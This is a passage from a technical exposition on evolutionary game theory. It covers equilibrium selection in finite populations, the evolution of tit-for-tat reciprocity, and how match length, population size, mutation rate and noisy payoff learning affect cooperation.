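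Larger populations make the efficient strategy's position worse. Random pairings become more representative as N grows, so A almost never comes out ahead when its share is below three quarters and almost always does when its share is above. The product then has about 3N/4 factors of μ/(1 − μ) and N/4 factors of the inverse, which leaves odds of roughly

(μ/(1 − μ))^(N/2)

Miękisz proves that at a low fixed mutation rate, a large enough population plays B nearly all the time. A large population has the same effect as a large number of matches, because both remove the effect of chance in who meets whom. The theorem also covers players who revise independently, if each revises so rarely that two seldom revise at once.

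In the review *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players*, Miękisz combines this with the small-population result. As a population with a low fixed mutation rate grows, it moves from the risk-dominant strategy to the efficient one and then back. The calculation for 20 players suggests that the middle stage requires mutation rates too low to matter in practice.

With simultaneous revision, a large population doesn't return to B at low mutation rates. At μ = 1%, the probability that exactly two players mutate and then meet shrinks roughly as exp(−0.01N). Leaving all A requires more than N/7 mutations, and the probability of that shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.25N). Miękisz states the result for every mutation rate below 1, but it fails at rates between 1/4 and 3/4. At those rates, a large all-A population has more than a quarter B-players after each round of mutation, so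 it switches to B and stays there.

### Rules that don't rely on copying

The order in which population size goes to infinity and the mutation rate goes to zero can also change which equilibrium is selected, even when everyone earns expected payoffs. In *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, Sandholm (2010) proves that this doesn't happen in two-strategy games if players use a noisy best response, which means they usually choose the strategy that does best against the current population but sometimes err. The long-run distribution has the same asymptotic form whichever limit is taken first, or if both are taken together. The selected strategy can still depend on the kind of noise, and a risk-dominant strategy isn't guaranteed to be selected under every such rule.

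Imitators, however, cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses, which is why the order mattered in the Snowdrift game. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) shows that the order stops mattering if each strategy has at least one player who never abandons it, because there is then always somebody to copy. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) left open how far the two orders give the same results when there are more than two strategies.

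### Which order suits a given case?

No real population has a mutation rate of zero or plays infinitely many matches, so the appropriate order of limits depends on which of the two is closer to its limit. *Stochastic stability in three-player games* says that infinitely many matches are a fair assumption if people play much faster than they adapt. How much faster they need to play depends on how rarely they make mistakes.

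In the population of 20 with simultaneous revision, the two conventions are about equally common when the most likely escapes from each have the same probability. Let g again be the chance that two A mutants come out ahead, and let h be the chance that three B mutants do. There are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible trios, so the balance is at

190 μ²g = 1,140 μ³h, or μ = g/(6h)

| Matches per update, m | g | h | Mutation rate below which A prevails |
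|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 84% | about 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 3.7 in a million | 18% | 3.4 in a million |

If mistakes are much rarer than this threshold, Robson and Vega-Redondo's order of limits is the better guide, and if they are much more common, Kandori and colleagues' order is. Ellison and colleagues suggest comparing μ with 1/m instead, because unrepresentative pairings cause most transitions when μ is much smaller than 1/m. But 1/m is far too high a threshold for predicting which convention prevails, and using it would predict the efficient convention in many cases where the other one prevails. With ten matches, 1/m is 10%, about 30,000 times the actual threshold, because the chance of a sufficiently lucky series of pairings falls exponentially with m.

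Simulations at realistic mutation rates suggest the same conclusion. In *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021) ran about 1.12 million simulations with 20 to 60 players on a ring and mutation rates between 1% and 10%. Players copied the most successful individual they could see. The more partners they played in each period, the less often the whole population coordinated on the efficient convention. The timing of revisions made little difference, but on average at least 90% of players could revise in each period, so the simulations don't test what happens when players revise one at a time.

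With more players, it takes more mutations to leave the all-A state by luck, and the dividing line moves in favour of the efficient strategy. For 100 players who revise simultaneously and mutate 1% of the time, B overtakes A only when each player has somewhat more than twenty matches per update. With that many matches, the population leaves either convention only about once in 10¹⁹ periods, so its starting convention matters more than either limit.

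## Does reciprocity evolve with short matches and few opponents?

Nearly all the matches in the last four sections were single games, in which players cannot react to each other. In a repeated match they can, so a strategy that rewards cooperation with cooperation may do better than defecting. Its success depends on the number of rounds k as well as on the population size N and the number of matches per update m. Chance can affect both which partners a player draws and how a match unfolds.

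### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for k rounds, in a population where everyone else always defects or also plays tit-for-tat. The total payoffs are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | a = 3k | b = k − 1 |
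| Always-defect | c = k + 4 | d = k |

Against a defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, because both players then defect. With one or two rounds, defecting earns at least as much against either partner. With three or more, each strategy does best against its own kind, and tit-for-tat spreads above the threshold

x* = (d − b)/(a − c + d − b) = 1/(2k − 3)

However long the match, a rare tit-for-tat player earns one point less than the defectors around it, so tit-for-tat never invades an infinite population of defectors. But the share of the population it needs to spread falls quickly as matches get longer, from 1/3 with three rounds to 1/17 with ten and 1/197 with a hundred.

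In a large finite population under weak selection, the one-third law says that a single tit-for-tat player beats the neutral benchmark if x* is below 1/3, which requires k to be above 3. Putting the payoffs into the exact condition for finite N gives

N > (4k + 3)/(2k − 6)

For ten rounds the condition is N > 43/14, so a population of four is large enough. Five rounds require at least six individuals, and four rounds require at least ten. With three rounds, no population is large enough.

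If the selection strength β is fixed, there is also an upper limit on the population size N at which tit-for-tat's fixation probability ρ exceeds the neutral benchmark, 1/N. Nowak and colleagues found that ρ relative to 1/N first rises and then falls as N grows. In very small populations, helping a competitor puts tit-for-tat at a disadvantage, while in very large ones tit-for-tat must spread through too many steps against selection. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, ten rounds and payoffs averaged per round, ρ exceeds 1/N from N = 4 to about 900.

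The upper limit depends strongly on the length of the match. Per round, tit-for-tat's initial disadvantage is 1/k, and it shrinks to zero over x*N steps. For large N the fixation probability therefore falls roughly as

exp(−βN/[2k(2k − 3)])

The exponent is βN/340 with ten rounds and βN/39,400 with a hundred. With ten times as many rounds, tit-for-tat can overcome defectors in a population about a hundred times as large.

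### From defection to tit-for-tat and back

Once tit-for-tat has taken over, defectors are very unlikely to replace it directly. In a population of a hundred with ten-round matches and β = 1, a lone defector takes over about once in 10³³ attempts. Defection can return much more easily if some players cooperate unconditionally. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

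Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate in finite populations with mutation. The population cycled from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back. Always-defect is the only strict equilibrium of the three, yet the population could spend nearly all of its time playing tit-for-tat.

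The rare-mutation chain shows when this happens. With N = 100, k = 10 and β = 1, a lone mutant's chances of taking over are:

| Mutant | Resident population | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | 4.4% |
| Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 1% |
| Always-defect | Always-cooperate | 87% |

A population playing tit-for-tat is replaced almost only through neutral drift, in which a mutant takes over with probability 1/N. A tit-for-tat mutant takes over an always-defect population with probability ρ. In the long run, the ratio of time spent in tit-for-tat to time spent in always-defect is therefore close to Nρ, which is also the tit-for-tat mutant's chance of taking over relative to a neutral mutant's. Here Nρ is 4.4, and the population plays tit-for-tat 81% of the time.

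| Population size N | Time in tit-for-tat, k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 63% | 69% |
| 100 | 21% | 81% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 45% | 96% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 98% |

Increasing the population size helps reciprocity at first because drift towards always-cooperate takes longer. Beyond some size, cooperating once without reward at the start of a match matters more, and defection prevails. With a hundred rounds, this happens at a population size between a hundred thousand and a million.

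These shares assume that each strategy mutates into either of the others equally often. If tit-for-tat mutated into always-cooperate ten times as often, its share at N = 100 and k = 10 would drop from 81% to about 30%. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that more restricted mutation among simple deterministic strategies leads to less cooperation than uniform mutation.

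The cycles can appear even when mutation is not rare. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) derives the properties of the oscillations in such simulations. They are quasi-cycles, which means that noise in a finite population sustains them, although the deterministic equation would settle at a fixed point.

Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, replaced the three strategies with a continuous set. A *reactive strategy* cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and *generous tit-for-tat* has p = 1 and a positive q, so it sometimes cooperates after a defection. In their process, mutants are rare and can have any strategy in the set. Each mutant takes over the population with its fixation probability under the Moran process. *A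 geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* compares this process to Kingman's House of Cards, a model from genetics in which mutants don't resemble their parents.

Imhof and Nowak then removed individual strategies from the set and concluded that tit-for-tat only weakly promotes cooperation, while always-cooperate strongly promotes the return of defection. This agrees with the three-strategy calculation, in which unconditional cooperators make up less than 1% of the long-run average at N = 100, but nearly every route back to defection goes through them.

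### What endless matches leave out

Endless matches give strategies that contain some randomness a single long-run payoff. To calculate it for two reactive strategies, let s₁ and s₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which each player cooperates. Player 1 cooperates with probability p₁ after a cooperative move and q₁ otherwise, so

s₁ = q₁ + (p₁ − q₁)s₂

and the same holds with the players swapped. Solving the two equations gives

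s₁ = [q₁ + (p₁ − q₁)q₂] / [1 − (p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂)]

For *memory-1* strategies, which also react to the player's own last move, a modeller must track four outcomes of a round: both players cooperate, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The two strategies determine how likely each outcome is to follow any given outcome. If every cooperation probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, these chances have a unique *stationary distribution*, a set of long-run frequencies that one more round leaves unchanged. A player's payoff per round is the average of the four payoffs, weighted by these frequencies. *Memory-2* strategies react to the last two rounds, so the calculation has sixteen states.

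This method leaves out the effect of the opening moves. If players make the wrong move once in ten thousand times, tit-for-tat in a population of defectors earns about 0.0001 less per round than the defectors do in an endless match, and 0.1 less per round in a ten-round match. Assuming endless matches therefore almost removes the disadvantage that keeps tit-for-tat from invading a population of defectors.

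They also make two tit-for-tat players look worse than they would be in practice, because errors eventually reduce their cooperation rate to one half. Each player then averages 2.25 per round, compared with nearly 3 in a ten-round match.

The strategies determine how quickly a match approaches its long-run frequencies. When two players use the same reactive strategy, the difference between the current cooperation rate and the long-run one is multiplied by p − q each round. After ten rounds, 3% of the difference remains for generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.3, compared with 99.8% for tit-for-tat with these errors. Endless matches are therefore a reasonable approximation for forgiving strategies but a poor one for strict tit-for-tat, which is often the first strategy to displace defectors.

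The effect of the first few rounds also limits how costly cooperation can be. In the donation game, a defector saves the cost c now and can lose at most b − c in each later round. If each round leads to another with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so players can sustain full cooperation only if

δ ≥ c/b

When c = 0.95b, full cooperation can be stable only if matches average at least twenty rounds. If they average ten, no strategy can make it stable, whatever the population size.

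### Learning from the last round

Glynatsi and colleagues modeled learners who remember only the last round of their last match and compare their payoff from that round with a role model's. The learners played the donation game with reactive strategies, in a population of 100 with rare mutation.

The comparison isolates the effect of luck. A match can end after any round, so the expected payoff in its last round equals the average payoff that modellers normally calculate. This average gives earlier rounds more weight because more matches reach them. Learners who use the last round therefore have an unbiased but very noisy measure of success. At β below 1, learning from the last round and learning from expected payoffs produced similar cooperation rates. As β rose further, cooperation increased when learners used expected payoffs and decreased when they used the last round.

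The reason is the nonlinear copying rule. Take a large population of generous tit-for-tat players with one defector. The residents cooperate with each other and earn b − c in every round. The defector gets b if its partner cooperated in the last round and 0 otherwise. The partner cooperates in the first round and with probability q in every later one, so the chance of b is 1 − δ + δq. If learners always copy whoever earned more, the defector loses most comparisons when this chance is below one half:

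q < 1 − 1/(2δ)

With last-round learning, generosity can therefore be at most 1/2 in long matches. This limit doesn't depend on b and c, because under such strong selection only the order of payoffs matters. With expected payoffs, the condition is q < 1 − c/(δb), which allows generosity close to 0.9 in long matches when b is ten times c.

The simulations agreed with this. With β = 1 and long matches, the average cooperation rates were:

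| Payoff that learners compare | b/c = 3 | b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 52% | 98% |
| Last round only | 37% | 51% |

At the higher benefit, defectors resisted an average of 798 mutants when learners used payoffs from the last round, compared with 159 when they used expected payoffs. One likely cause is that a few tit-for-tat players among defectors earn b − c only when they meet each other, and otherwise almost always earn the same as the defectors. With c = 1, b = 10 and β = 1, a lead of 9 has hardly more effect on copying than a lead of 4. Averaging the same gain over many matches would give tit-for-tat players a small but steady lead. When tit-for-tat players are rare, selection is about 4.5 times as strong under expected payoffs.

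If learners remember two payoffs and b is more than twice c, the limit on generosity rises to 1/√2, or about 0.707. A defector then averages b, b/2 or 0, and only b beats the residents' payoff. The defector averages b only by getting b both times, which has probability q². This probability is below one half when q is below 1/√2. Glynatsi and colleagues obtained this limit both for two rounds with one partner and for one round with each of two partners. In their simulations, cooperation came close to the level for expected payoffs when learners remembered two payoffs, or two rounds with each of two partners. The same happened when learners used their average payoff over a whole match with a single partner. With that average, the limit on generosity returns to 1 − c/b in long matches.

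The argument about generosity reverses when b is less than 2c. If c is 95% of b, expected payoffs allow q of at most 0.05 in long matches, while last-round learning under very strong selection still allows 0.5. The defector earns a lot on average from the few partners who forgive it, but it loses most individual comparisons by a small amount. At β = 10, with b = 1, the last-round limit falls to about 0.2, because learners often ignore a lead of only 0.05. However, sustaining cooperation takes more than resisting a lone defector. When Glynatsi and colleagues varied the benefit with β = 1, expected payoffs consistently gave more cooperation.

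### One partner and a short match

Even when players remember a whole match exactly, their payoffs can depend on which partner they happen to draw. With tit-for-tat and always-defect again, and one ten-round match per player, a tit-for-tat player averages 3 per round against another tit-for-tat player and 0.9 against a defector. A defector averages 1.4 against a tit-for-tat player and 1 against another defector. As in the Stag Hunt, the cooperative strategy has both the highest and the lowest payoff, so tit-for-tat players outscore defectors less often than defectors outscore them, but by a larger margin.

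In an infinite population under pairwise comparison, tit-for-tat spreads above these shares:

| Rounds per match, k | Expected payoffs | One match each, β = 1 | One match each, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 48% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 8.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

At β = 10, a tit-for-tat player that met a defector has a 0.73 probability of copying a defector who is only 0.1 ahead. With ten rounds, this copying raises the threshold from 6% to 40%. If everyone plays ten matches instead of one, the threshold falls to about 7%. Longer matches also protect tit-for-tat, because the defector's lead shrinks as 1/k and eventually has no noticeable effect on copying.

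Short matches therefore hinder reciprocity more when each player has few opponents. Tit-for-tat can spread from a small minority if each player plays ten rounds with each of ten partners, or a hundred rounds with one partner, but not if each plays only ten rounds with one partner and selection is strong.

### Frequent mutation

The rare-mutation chain predicts almost universal defection in very large populations, but people try new behaviour much more often than the chain assumes. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, by Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, examines how more frequent mutation affects reciprocity when everybody plays everybody and learners compare expected payoffs. Most of its simulations have 100 or 200 individuals with reactive strategies, endless matches and β = 10.

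When mutation was rare, cooperation was low whenever the cost exceeded half the benefit. At a mutation rate of 1%, cooperation could remain high at costs well above that. Reactive strategies did best at mutation rates of 1% to 3%, and memory-1 strategies at 3% to 5%. If everyone mutated at every update, players would cooperate at random half the time. As the mutation rate fell, cooperation dropped towards zero, then rose sharply at a rate of about 10%, and fell again when mutation became rare.

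Tkadlec and colleagues explain the peak with a population of always-defect, generous tit-for-tat and always-cooperate players. They prove that a large population of this kind almost always defects when mutation is very rare. Endless matches don't prevent this, because generous tit-for-tat keeps giving to defectors throughout the match. But frequent mutation keeps adding generous tit-for-tat players to a population of defectors until there are enough of these players to do well together.

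Mutation also helps once reciprocators are common. It keeps introducing a few defectors, and unconditional cooperators lose more to them than reciprocators do. Selection therefore disfavors unconditional cooperators, which would otherwise spread by drift.

A rough calculation shows why this protection also needs a large population. Suppose b = 1, c = 0.7, q = 0.1 and β = 10, three of which are values from their example. If the mutation rate is 1% and a third of mutants are defectors, selection keeps defectors at about 0.4% of the population. Against a defector, an unconditional cooperator loses c in every round, while a generous tit-for-tat player loses only 0.1c on average. Reciprocators therefore have an advantage over unconditional cooperators of about 0.0027 per round. Multiplying this by βN gives 2.7 in a population of 100 and 27 in a population of 1,000, so drift can still compete with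 selection in the smaller population but hardly in the larger one.

In their simulations of the three strategies with 100 individuals, cooperation reached about 90% at mutation rates of roughly 2.5% to 6%. At rates below 0.4%, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time.

### Larger populations with one match each

Nowak extended this work to much larger populations by letting each individual pick m partners, usually one, instead of playing everybody. Computation then grows roughly in proportion to the population size N, which allowed simulations of up to 100,000 individuals.

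For a donation game with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 20/21, about 0.95, and memory-2 strategies, the median efficiency over ten runs was:

| Population size N | Mutation rate | Median efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 |

Efficiency is the average payoff, scaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. In the donation game it equals the cooperation rate, because each act of cooperation raises the combined payoff by b − c. Memory-1 strategies also reached high efficiency in large populations when the cost of cooperating was 0.95. At a cost of 0.99, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500 and reached only 0.91 in a population of 100,000.

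Nowak measured how long memory-1 populations stayed in cooperative and defective states. At a cost of 0.95 with β = 10, spells of defection lasted around 100,000 generations when mutation was rare, but a few hundred at a mutation rate of about 0.5%. More mutation also shortened spells of cooperation in a population of 100, but in a population of 1,000, moderate mutation lengthened them, to about 50,000 generations at a rate of 0.03%. This pattern is consistent with a steady supply of different strategies protecting large populations from drifting towards unconditional cooperation.

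Large populations do not help tit-for-tat in the rare-mutation chain, so these results depend on the supply of mutants. They also depend on how mutants are generated. In most of Nowak's simulations, each cooperation probability in a new strategy is equally likely to be nearly 0, nearly 1, or anywhere in between, so one in 81 memory-1 mutants is nearly exact tit-for-tat. If the probabilities are drawn uniformly, only one mutant in a hundred million has all four within 0.01 of tit-for-tat. When Nowak used uniform draws, many games did not reach their maximum payoff.

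Raising m from 1 to 100 had no discernible effect in simulations of memory-1 strategies across a grid of Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Harmony games, with a thousand individuals, a mutation rate of 1% and β = 10. Another version changed both the timing of updates and the payoff information. One individual updated at a time, and after each match a player's new score was the average of its old score and its latest payoff. With a thousand individuals, mean efficiency over the grid in this version was 0.98.

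### Why do the verdicts on noise differ?

Glynatsi and colleagues found that learning from one payoff can greatly reduce cooperation, while Nowak found that one match is enough. Their models differ in several ways, and the model of Tkadlec and colleagues (2023) is intermediate between the two.

| | Glynatsi and colleagues | Tkadlec and colleagues | Nowak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs compared | last round up to one whole match, or expected payoffs | expected payoffs against everybody | total from 2m matches on average, usually with m = 1 |
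| Length of a match | 100 or 1,000 rounds on average | endless | endless, with 1,000 rounds on average in one test |
| Population size N | 100 | mostly 100 to 200 | 100 to 100,000 |
| Mutation | mainly the rare limit | varied, best at a few per cent | varied, often 1% |
| New strategies | uniform draw | mainly uniform draw | usually biased towards 0 and 1 |
| Main strategy sets | reactive, memory-1 | reactive, memory-1, deterministic memory-2 | memory-1, memory-2 |
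| Selection strength β | mostly 1 | 10 | mostly 10 |

The most important difference is what a single payoff measures. For Glynatsi and colleagues, it can be the outcome of one round. For Nowak, it is the exact long-run average of an endless match, so the draw of partners is random but the result of each match is not. Nowak describes this as very limited payoff information, but only the number of partners is limited, since the information about each match is complete.

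The case in Glynatsi and colleagues' work that is closest to the other paper is the one where learners use the average payoff from one whole match. It produced nearly as much cooperation as when learners use expected payoffs, so the two papers agree where their assumptions are most alike. The difference in payoff information is therefore enough to explain why their results differ, without invoking population size or mutation.

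Stronger selection cannot explain why Nowak found no effect. Nowak used β = 10, but Glynatsi and colleagues found in simulations that last-round learning did more harm as β rose above 1. The strategy set is also unlikely to explain the difference, because Glynatsi and colleagues saw the same harm with memory-1 strategies, the set in which Nowak varied m.

Population size and mutation could still hide an effect of noise on cooperation. When mutants were rare, last-round learning made defectors about five times harder to replace. In a large population with frequent mutation, spells of cooperation might last a hundred times as long as spells of defection. If noise then made the spells of defection five times as long, cooperation would fall only from 99% to 95%. An effect of m would be much easier to detect in a population of a hundred at a high cost, where efficiency is near one half, than in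 a population where nearly every game already reaches its maximum.

Endless matches also remove the small first-round lead that made luck harmful to tit-for-tat in ten-round matches. Nowak's test with finite matches gave nearly the same results as endless ones, but its matches averaged 1,000 rounds. In the earlier example, the threshold for tit-for-tat falls from 40% with ten rounds to 0.5% with 1,000, even with one match each and β = 10. Increasing m should therefore make a large difference in ten-round matches.
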